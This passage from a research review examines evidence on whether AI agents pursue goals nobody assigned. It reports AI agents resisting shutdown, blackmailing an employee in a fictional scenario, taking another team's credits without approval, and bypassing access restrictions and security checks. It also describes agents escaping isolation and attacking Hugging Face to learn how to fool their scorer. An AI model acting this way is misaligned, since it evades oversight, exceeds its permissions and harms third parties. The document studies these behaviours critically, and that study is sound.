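Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Drift No More?* that drift usually levelled off over a conversation, rather than growing as it would if small errors kept adding up. In one task, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a more conversational tone and personal anecdotes. In another, models played customers with their own goals in τ-bench's shopping and airline tasks.

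Dongre and colleagues measured how far a model's next-token probabilities were from GPT-4.1's at every turn, using GPT-4.1 as a stand-in for behaviour that fits the goal. The gap fluctuated but did not keep growing. In τ-bench, reminding models of their goal at turns four and seven reduced the average gap by 6% to 12%, depending on the model.

They interpret this as a balance between random disturbances and a force that pulls the model back. To estimate the stable level, they fitted the line

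change in drift = *a* + *b* × current drift

If *b* is negative, high drift tends to fall and low drift tends to rise, toward a stable level of −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, which gives a stable level of 20.4. With reminders, this level fell to 17.6 for the 8B model but rose slightly for the larger Llama 3.1 70B, from 14.8 to 15.7.

A negative slope is much weaker evidence of a restoring force than it seems. When someone rolls a die repeatedly, the roll after a six is on average 2.5 lower, and the roll after a one is on average 2.5 higher. The same formula gives a slope of −1 and a stable level of 3.5, although nothing pulls the rolls back toward that level. The slopes without reminders were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43, and the first two are close to what independent variation around a constant average would produce. By contrast, the hiker who corrects a tenth of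 her error before each step would give a slope of about −0.1.

Errors did not accumulate in these short conversations. This matters because accumulating errors are one reason to expect capable agents to become less coherent. But a model that reread its instructions and started afresh each turn would produce the same pattern without having to recover from anything. Old mistakes also matter less in a rewriting task than in managing a portfolio, where they remain until the agent corrects them.

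The level at which drift stabilizes may have little to do with goals. Llama models write differently from GPT-4.1 even at the start of a conversation, so part of the constant gap between them may be a difference in style. Dongre and colleagues acknowledge that another reference model could give different estimates. Even if a real force held drift steady, the model could still be far from its assigned goal.

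### Coding agents drift more easily toward security

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents drifted much more easily in one direction than in the other. Copying earlier steps may not fully explain this difference, because it should carry an agent in either direction.

Researchers gave each agent 12 programming requests in random order, along with a standing rule that favoured one value over another. For example, one rule favoured convenience over security by requiring the agent to write test passwords directly into the code. The code included comments with arguments against the rule. The researchers also tested the opposite rule, with comments in favour of convenience, and ran both versions without the comments. A program checked whether the agent's code broke the rule.

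GPT-5 mini drifted most. In one test, the rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check, and the comments favoured keeping the check. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. The requests came in random order, so harder requests at the end cannot explain the rise. When the rule favoured security, comments against it had little effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave way to comments that favoured security over convenience or privacy over usefulness, but it rarely broke the rule about skipping checks. Grok Code Fast 1, from xAI, was the clearest exception, because it gave up privacy in response to comments.

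This asymmetry suggests that training gave at least two of the models a pull toward secure and private code that competes with their instructions. That would be better evidence of an unassigned goal than drift in whichever direction the context pushes. But the comments on the two sides may not have been equally persuasive. The strongest privacy comment cited a critical violation found by outside auditors and banned the required behaviour with immediate effect. A careful human programmer might well treat this as a newer instruction from someone with more authority. It is hard to write an equally credible comment in favour of exposing people's data.

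Saebo and colleagues' measure also differs slightly from drift away from a goal, because the agent's task was to build the requested feature and the rule only limited how it could do so. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang studied a conflict between task and rule in which the agent could not complete the task without breaking a safety rule. Their agents tended to break the rule to keep pursuing the goal, and better reasoning made this worse because the models used it to justify the violation.

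Reasoning helped most of the models in the trading simulation stay closer to their assigned goal, and here it helped agents pursue their goal in violation of a safety rule. We would expect both results if reasoning makes models better optimizers for assigned goals. A test of drift should therefore record separately whether the agent still pursues its goal and whether it still follows the rules for reaching it.

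## Do a model's preferences stay the same across contexts?

The trading and coding agents had assigned goals, so researchers knew in advance which outcomes to look for. To find an unassigned goal, they can start with a model's preferences, meaning its tendency to choose some outcomes over others, whether or not it feels anything.

Convergence here can mean that a model chooses the same outcomes however someone asks, that different models choose the same outcomes as each other, or that a model acts to bring about the outcomes it prefers. An optimizer has to choose consistently and act on what it prefers, but its preferences don't have to match those of other models.

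### From choices to a ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which state of the world they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The models could answer only "A" or "B". Because models don't always give the same answer, the researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the options.

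They then fitted a random utility model, which assumes that the value a model places on an outcome varies from answer to answer around a fixed average. In their version the variation follows a bell curve, and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)]

Here μ is an outcome's average value and σ² is its variance. The function Φ turns the result into a probability, which is 50% when the result is 0 and 84% when it is 1.

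In an invented example, a model chooses a flat over a kayak 84% of the time and a kayak over a parrot 69% of the time. If each outcome has a variance of 0.5, the square root in the formula equals 1, so the flat's average value must be 1.0 above the kayak's, and the kayak's 0.5 above the parrot's. The flat is then 1.5 above the parrot, and the formula predicts that the model will choose it over the parrot 93% of the time. If the model does, a single ranking explains all three frequencies. If it instead chooses the parrot over the flat 60% of the time, its preferences are circular, and any ranking will get the more frequent choice wrong in at least one pair.

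Three outcomes are too few for a serious test of the formula, because the variances can also be adjusted to improve the fit. But 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the formula has only 1,000 numbers to adjust. Mazeika and colleagues could therefore test it on choices they had left out of the fit, and it predicted these more accurately for larger models. They also sampled sets of three outcomes and checked for circular preferences, where a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of these sets were circular, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

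This partly answers Shah's objection that any behaviour fits some utility function, because the function here has to predict choices it wasn't fitted to. It shows that large models answer this kind of question in an orderly way.

### Does self-agreement grow with capability?

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found a similar trend in 20 models that had to carry out whichever task they chose. Some choices were between questions to answer, and others between professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark. On the questions, more capable models had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67.

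Part of this trend comes from models that tend to choose the option in a particular position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation on the questions was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On the professional tasks, the correlation was −0.25, which was also not significant.

Wang and colleagues prefer not to exclude these models, because they consider choosing by position incoherent, whatever the cause. Mazeika and colleagues think a model that always answers "A" is expressing indifference, so they count such answers as a 50–50 split, which makes their utility functions predict choices better. Both readings are defensible. On either one, some of the apparent growth in coherence comes from stronger models no longer answering by position, an improvement that has little to do with goals.

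A harder test changes the outcomes slightly. If a model prefers a new library to a new park, it should also prefer a library with longer opening hours to the same park. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ordered from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. When models chose between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average. But when the versions were compared with other outcomes, a model chose each version at least as often as the one below it in only 59.5% of cases.

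This measure is too strict in that one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. In 77% of cases, the better versions still won significantly more often overall. The measure is also too lenient, because a model passes if its choices never change. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80%, but the smallest share of significant upward trends, 58%, and its average results were nearly flat. Some of its passes may come from comparisons in which the better versions made no difference to its choices. Ignoring those improvements can be sensible when the other outcome matters far more, but such passes are weak evidence of finely ordered preferences.

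Pass rates did not rise steadily with size in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family. Without reasoning, the smallest model passed 25% of the time, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. With reasoning, the rates were 58%, 74% and 59%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. Three models from one developer cannot refute a trend across 20 or more models, particularly since developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones. But that trend depends partly on very weak models, so it may not continue among the strongest.

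### Rewording the question and changing the role

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed the same when the questions changed superficially. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed them after long passages of unrelated software code. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated. However, every variant forced a choice between two options. The outcomes being compared also included things as different as a kayak and a devastating asteroid impact, so the correlations could stay high even if outcomes of similar value changed order.

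Changing the available answers had a much larger effect. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked the same model to compare lives in 11 countries on a rating scale. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others when the scale had no neutral point, but chose "no preference" for every pair when one was included.

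Mazeika and colleagues could reply that forced choices reveal a bias that doesn't show when a model can answer neutrally. That bias would matter if a model had to dispatch a single ambulance to one of two calls, because it would have no neutral option. But a model that takes the neutral option whenever it can is not acting to save more lives in one country than in another. The forced choices are evidence of a bias that could do harm in some decisions, but much weaker evidence of a goal.

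Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often shifted the results by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, the models rated job applicants' cover letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The role significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism. The researchers chose roles they thought should agree on what makes a good letter, though an applicant and a manager might reasonably disagree.

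Mazeika and colleagues' own data show a larger effect of role. To map political bias, they told a model that it was a particular politician and fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. A short instruction was enough to replace one set of preferences with a very different one, as the argument from context predicts. This result is not decisive, because the model was asked to play a politician, and an actor with firm opinions of their own could do the same. A better test would use an incidental role that has nothing to do with the question, such as the tired night-shift clerk.

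Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, made irrelevant changes of this kind to a well-being questionnaire. Four models rated 42 statements about things like their autonomy and sense of purpose. In some versions, they also had to put a flower emoji after every word or pretend to dislike cats. These additions generally changed the ratings, but the answers within each version were somewhat consistent rather than random.

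### Why different models prefer similar things

Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models have more similar utilities, which they call utility convergence. A fall in noise could produce much of this effect even if the models' underlying preferences were not converging on a common goal. Suppose two small models have the same underlying ranking, but half of the variation in each one's fitted utilities is noise. Their utilities will have a correlation of about 0.5. If two larger models have that same ranking but noise makes up only a tenth of the variation, the correlation will be about 0.9.

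Noise is probably not the whole explanation. On professional tasks, Wang and colleagues found that weak models tended to agree more with other weak models, and strong models with other strong ones. If weak models were just noisier, they should agree least with each other. The preferences themselves seem to change with capability, or with the training that strong models share.

Agreement between models also depends on the task. For a typical pair of models, preferences between types of question correlated at about 0.79, but preferences between industries on the professional tasks correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs hardly agreed at all. When Wang and colleagues let the models write about anything, another model labelled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative". When the researchers gave the models free time with a web browser and a command line, the models chose different activities.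 Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from overlapping training data. This is plausible, because developers train their models on much of the same text, which is full of human judgments about what is good. People write, for example, that they want poverty to fall and asteroids to miss Earth. A model that predicts such text well will give the answer its writers would probably give, so two such models will give similar answers.

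Language models can have consistent preferences without acting on them. Imagine two programs that rank recipes, both fitted to the same million customer ratings. Both rank chocolate cake above boiled cabbage, and with more data their rankings become more consistent and more alike, but neither program tries to get cake. To do that, a program would also have to notice opportunities to get cake, choose steps that lead to it and try again when a step fails. Fitting a program to ratings doesn't train it to do any of this. Language models do learn to plan and recover from setbacks in other parts of their training, but mostly for goals that someone assigns. Whether they also apply these skills to preferences they picked up from text is a separate question.

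Ajayi and colleagues' result for a base model, GLM-4.5, fits this account. How desirable a version was helped predict the model's choices in 99 of the 100 sets of outcomes, so the model had rough preferences before any reinforcement learning could have rewarded it for acting on them. It passed the strict ordering test only 10% of the time, but this probably exaggerates how disordered its preferences were. The researchers scored it from its exact probabilities, so even a tiny dip would count as a failure.

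Post-training could add to the similarity, since developers reward many of the same qualities. Wang and colleagues had no base models to compare, so they couldn't separate the effect of post-training from that of shared data. Models trained on deliberately different text would provide a better test. If the larger ones still had more similar preferences, shared data could not be the main reason.

### When a choice has consequences

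If models learned their preferences mainly as answers to questions, those preferences may have little effect on what the models do. Mazeika and colleagues found some sign of an effect when they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, though the models were still only answering questions. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

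Tagliabue and Dung let three Claude models act on their interests in a simulated building. They asked each model what it would like to talk about, then filled four rooms with letters to it. One room held letters about the model's favourite topics, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a tour, the model could move freely and choose which letters to read.

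In one version, after the agent had read four letters, it received 200 coins and had to pay to enter rooms. The room with its favourite topics cost 20 coins and the room with the criticism cost 2. In another version, the agent earned coins for entering rooms, 2 for the favourite topics and 20 for the criticism. A model with a firm preference should give up some coins to satisfy it, as an animal may cross an unpleasant area to reach food.

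Stated interests and room choices were reliably correlated overall, though more clearly in some models and conditions than in others. This is better evidence than a questionnaire. The rooms changed places between sessions, so a habit of entering room 1 cannot explain the correlation. But the agent saw a record of up to 100 of its recent actions. An agent that happened to begin with letters about consciousness might have kept reading them because they were in its history, just as the trading agents kept buying stocks they had already bought. Starting each agent with a record of visits to a room it had not chosen would show how strong its preference was.

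The models tested by Wang and colleagues also had to do the task they chose. When offered a short or a double-length version of the same task, most models chose the short version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. The gap was wider in more capable models. Wang and colleagues consider this an emergent preference, because developers want models to do tedious work. Alternatively, a model trained to give correct answers might learn to prefer short lists because each extra item to sort is another chance to make an error, whereas a metaphor can't be wrong in the same way.

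In both experiments, the model got what it preferred just by choosing it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for an outcome they preferred. They fitted utilities for seven models, and the fits predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of other models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

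Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models were able to write better entries. After a direct appeal to make an effort, their entries won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models did write worse entries when winning would fund something harmful than when the prompt mentioned no sponsor, but Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that post-training had probably taught the models to avoid.

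This is the strongest evidence here that a model can have consistent preferences without working to satisfy them. It doesn't rule out a small effect, since many of the outcomes were lives saved in one group or another, and even the lowest-ranked were worth funding. The models could also bring about the outcome only by writing well, and they may not have treated the sponsor's promise as real. An agent that can change files, send messages or obtain access has more direct ways to get what it prefers.

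## Do agents take steps toward a goal that nobody asked for?

A system that steers toward an outcome should find useful steps that its instructions don't mention, such as gaining access or avoiding shutdown. These instrumental steps are therefore evidence that it is pursuing a goal. For example, the parcel agent might borrow a boat to get past the flooded road without anyone suggesting it.

But the agent borrowed the boat to reach its assigned goal, so an unrequested step doesn't show that an agent has an unassigned goal. The same step can also serve many goals, so it is weak evidence of which goal the agent has. An agent that blocks its own shutdown halfway through a job may only be trying to finish the job.

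### Tests from 2025

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduces InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks in which a model could try to evade shutdown, copy itself, hide unwanted behaviour or pretend to be aligned, among other things. Another model judges whether each answer contains reasoning of this kind, so the score covers only what the tested model writes.

Palisade Research's shutdown test, also from 2025, gave models a chance to prevent their own shutdown. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the models received a message partway through the task saying that their next request for a question would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. Some models overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to.

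The results depend heavily on the instructions, because a model must choose between finishing the problems and accepting the shutdown. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites a follow-up analysis that attributes much of the shutdown resistance to ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that most of the results for twelve of the models might well be evidence against widespread resistance.

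Anthropic's agentic misalignment study (2025) placed models in fictional companies and gave them a goal that an employee might obstruct. In one scenario, a model learned from an email that the employee was having an affair with a colleague and used this to blackmail the employee. In other cases, models leaked information.

### Lessons from a chimpanzee

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares such studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers collected impressive examples of signing, but when the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realizing it. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think that research on AI scheming (the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) relies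 too much on similar anecdotes.

One example that Summerfield and colleagues discuss is the story that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues also say that Anthropic, in the supplementary materials for its blackmail study, acknowledges that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

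They also object that a frightening story can make an ordinary result look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert might waver after reading that another is better. Nobody would call that dangerous, but a model that wavers between solving maths problems and shutting down may be doing the same thing.

They don't claim that scheming is impossible, but they ask for control conditions and rates. A tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may have made a mistake, and only a pattern of such calls would suggest cheating. This standard is right for estimating what a model tends to do, but less persuasive for deciding on safeguards, since a single destructive act can matter even if such acts are rare.

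Researchers have since built tests closer to what Summerfield and colleagues want. *SchemeArena* (2026) varies each part of a scenario separately, and tests both whether agents scheme voluntarily and whether they can scheme when given guidance.

### Changing one condition at a time

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues published the most informative of these controlled tests in May 2026. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, seven tasks that a remote office worker might do at a computer terminal. Each task has an official route and a shortcut. In one, a team's cloud budget is running out and the provider will soon slow the team's services. The official route is to scale the services down and request an extension, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent can keep a machine running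 by tampering with the controls that are about to switch it off.

The prompt never mentions the shortcut. The agent has to find it among policy documents, logs and tools, and a program checks the system's state to see whether the agent used the shortcut. Every task has eight versions, and each model attempted each version three times, for a total of 210 runs per version. The counts in the table follow from the totals and differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

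| Version | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Vague policy on the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

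Agents used the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. In 18 of these, the policy allowed it.

The comparison between the two permitted versions is the clearest evidence of goal pursuit. Agents were allowed to use the shortcut in both, but they used it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. An agent that tended to acquire credits or access regardless of its task would have taken them in both versions.

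Blocking the official route had the largest effect on whether agents used the shortcut, but they still didn't use it in 173 of the 210 blocked runs. In most cases where an agent did use a shortcut, it had tried the official route first. When scaling down services left a shortfall of 500 credits, GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, transferred the credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. An optimizer whose only goal was to finish the task would have made the transfer, so either GPT-5.5's goal included following the rules or it pursued the task less strongly.

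The models' rates varied widely around the average. Gemini 3 Flash used a shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. The eight models from other developers had a combined rate of 2.2%. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 85% of all cases. The differences between models would be hard to explain without differences in training, and they do not look like a steady effect of capability.

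Seven short tasks with no real users are a limited sample, and an agent that behaves well for an hour might still misbehave over a week.

### A model that kept trying

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described problems with an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. When earlier models met a restriction in their environment, they usually stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

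In one case, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. Its user had told it to post the result only to the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's rules called for submitting results to a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then submitted the result publicly. Earlier models had given up on that step.

This is persistence after a disturbance, which a supporter of convergence would expect to increase with capability. But the model was also following an instruction, although it was the wrong one of two. In another case, it worked around a security check to get at other systems' private solutions, and it openly told the user so, which an agent with a secret goal would have had a reason to hide.

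OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. Some of the unwanted steps may therefore come from an agent that forgets the limits on a task but keeps pursuing it. OpenAI chose which examples to publish and gave no rates, so the examples show that such behaviour occurs, but we can infer little from them about how often.

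### The attack on Hugging Face

In a much larger incident the same month, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark that required each agent to break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. METR evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and its two investigators worked with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

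The agents that started the message exchange mostly had impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. The agents soon found the correct answers another way, but they believed that the scorer would read their records and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They did much of what followed, including the attack, to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

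They were mistaken, because OpenAI had not included such a check, and they could have submitted their answers at once. The attack therefore makes little sense as a way to get a high score unless we take into account what the agents believed. Dennett recommends the intentional stance for cases like this. Someone who knew only the agents' goal and their false belief could have predicted that they would look for information about the scorer, though not that they would look for it at Hugging Face.

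METR had an AI system label the motives in the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records, with most records showing several motives. The investigators did not check these labels carefully. They found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to come across something useful. One leading coordinator seemed to lose interest after finding no connection between Hugging Face and its own task, which is what one would expect if the attack was only a means of completing the task.

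The agents' cooperation is weak evidence for the prediction that agents with different final goals will converge on the same instrumental steps. These agents had different programs to break into, but they all expected the same kind of scorer, so information about it was useful to all of them for the same reason.

Helping other agents is a better candidate for an unassigned goal. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances in order to gain information for the group. One described the sacrifice as rational because its chances were already close to zero. Many of them believed that the scorer would reject them anyway, so they were giving up less than it seems. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

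The figure of 700 out of 1,200 is easy to misread because it leaves out the agents that never found the message exchange. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so 700 is at most a few percent of the total. That percentage isn't a fair rate either, because many of the other agents had solvable tasks or never had the opportunity to join. The 700 cases also aren't independent. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and they read and answered each other's messages. If one copy tends to follow the group, hundreds of copies in the same group will do so together.

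### What could explain the steps

An agent that takes a step nobody requested may be pursuing a goal it wasn't given, but it may also be pursuing its assigned task by unwelcome means. It may have learned the habit from training that rewarded such steps, misunderstood what it was allowed to do, or adopted a role that the scenario suggested. A single run may not show which explanation is right, but they predict different behaviour when an experimenter changes the situation.

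| Explanation | The goal changes, so the step no longer helps | A clear rule forbids the step | The obstacle disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned task by unwelcome means | the step stops | it continues if the task matters more to the agent than the rule | the agent uses the official route |
| Habit from training | it continues where the situation resembles training | little changes unless training covered such rules | it may continue without being needed |
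| Confusion about permission | it may stop, since there is no reason for it | it stops | it becomes rarer |
| Role suggested by the scenario | it continues while the story stays the same | it depends on whether the character would obey | it continues if it suits the character |
| Unassigned goal | it continues if it serves that other goal | it continues, perhaps covertly | it continues if it serves that other goal |

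The controlled test mostly supports the first explanation. Agents took the shortcut more often when they needed it and almost never when it was useless.

Confusion explains some of the rest. Making the policy vague raised the count from 4 to 14. In a small follow-up on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common, the two Gemini models used the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did an approved way to report the problem. The second result suggests that some agents had understood the rule but lacked an acceptable way to finish. Confusion explains much less of the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that many agents recognized the attack as outside their task, and a few had ethical doubts, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote that the task was impossible and its peers were attacking too, so it should continue. Very few considered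 alerting a human, and none did.

Habits are harder to test because they can depend on the situation. For example, outcome-based training could teach an agent the habit "when the usual way fails, try any other way that works", which would produce nearly the same behaviour as pursuing the task. The behaviour would differ only where the other way would not help.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran InstrumentalEval on 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, saved at different stages of training. The share of answers with instrumental reasoning was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers and 38.2% after training on preferences between answers. During reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, the share reached 46.1% at step 200, then fell to 11.8% in the final version. A larger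 model in the same family also declined overall, starting at 35.5% and ending at 22.4%.

The peak is less certain than the fall. The saved versions on either side of it scored 34.2% and 38.2%, and two judge models agreed on only 55% of the answers at the peak. The fall may partly reflect the 1,024-token limit that Alparslan and colleagues set on answers. If the model came to reason at greater length during training, the limit would have cut off more of its conclusions before they reached the judge. Taken at face value, the results count against the idea that any reward for correct outcomes makes a model more inclined to seek power. They don't show what happens when training rewards agents for getting past obstacles. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR has proposed that investigators of incidents check whether bad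 behaviour goes back to particular training runs. METR's own investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

Role-playing is a plausible explanation for the blackmail, because the scenario reads like a thriller in which everything points to one next move. Hopman and colleagues (2026), cited by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, found little scheming in realistic settings but a strong effect from prompt phrases that encourage the model to act independently. In the office tasks, however, raising the stakes and adding existential framing did not increase the use of shortcuts, although a model playing the AI from the stories should have responded to such cues. Agents clearly mentioned that they might be in a test in only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts, and they avoided the shortcut in ten of those. Other agents may have suspected a test without writing it down.

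This evidence falls far short of showing that agents have a goal nobody assigned. The office tasks never tested a final goal that the shortcut would harm, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that a step's usefulness for one task doesn't show that agents would take it whatever their final goal. Suppose an agent has disabled the shutdown controls to finish an analysis, and its next job is to free up the machine as soon as possible. An agent pursuing only its assigned job would leave the controls alone and let the machine shut down. If it disabled them again, even though the rule was clear and there was no other obstacle to the job, that would be much harder to explain by its instructions.

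## How has goal pursuit changed across model generations, and how much is due to the scaffold?

Nobody has measured goal-directedness in the same way across several generations of models. The closest substitute is METR's time-horizon series, which tracks the length of tasks that successive models can complete. A longer horizon may mean that a model sticks to its task better, knows more, or has a better scaffold.

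### From minutes to hours

METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of a task. An agent then attempts each task several times. The next step, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* both describe, is to fit a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write the curve is

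*P*(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ]

where *t* is the length of the task, *k* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This *h* is the 50% horizon. It refers to human working time, and agents typically finish several times faster.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
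| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The first five rows come from METR's January re-estimate (METR, 2026), and the last comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. In the January data, the horizon doubled about every 131 days from 2023 onward and every 89 days from 2024 onward.

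The longest measurements in the series are uncertain. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest. Once a model solves some of the hardest tasks, few remain that can show where its limit lies. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, called the measurement for Claude Opus 4.6 "extremely noisy". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

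METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

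Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the increase from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within this easier range.

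Agents do less well on work outside the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their 50% horizon on this work is therefore perhaps two or three hours, well below METR's figure for a model released eight months earlier. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's data that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

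The difference matters for convergence because the benchmark leaves out or rarely includes some of the disturbances a system would have to get past to count as an optimizer. According to METR's own list, quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the tasks involve no other agents and rarely punish a mistake.

### A constant risk of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of why agents do worse on longer tasks. He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, like a radioactive atom that is equally likely to decay at any moment. If *h* is the 50% horizon, then

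*P*(success) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours succeeds on a quarter of eight-hour tasks and an eighth of twelve-hour tasks. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, is *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32*h*.

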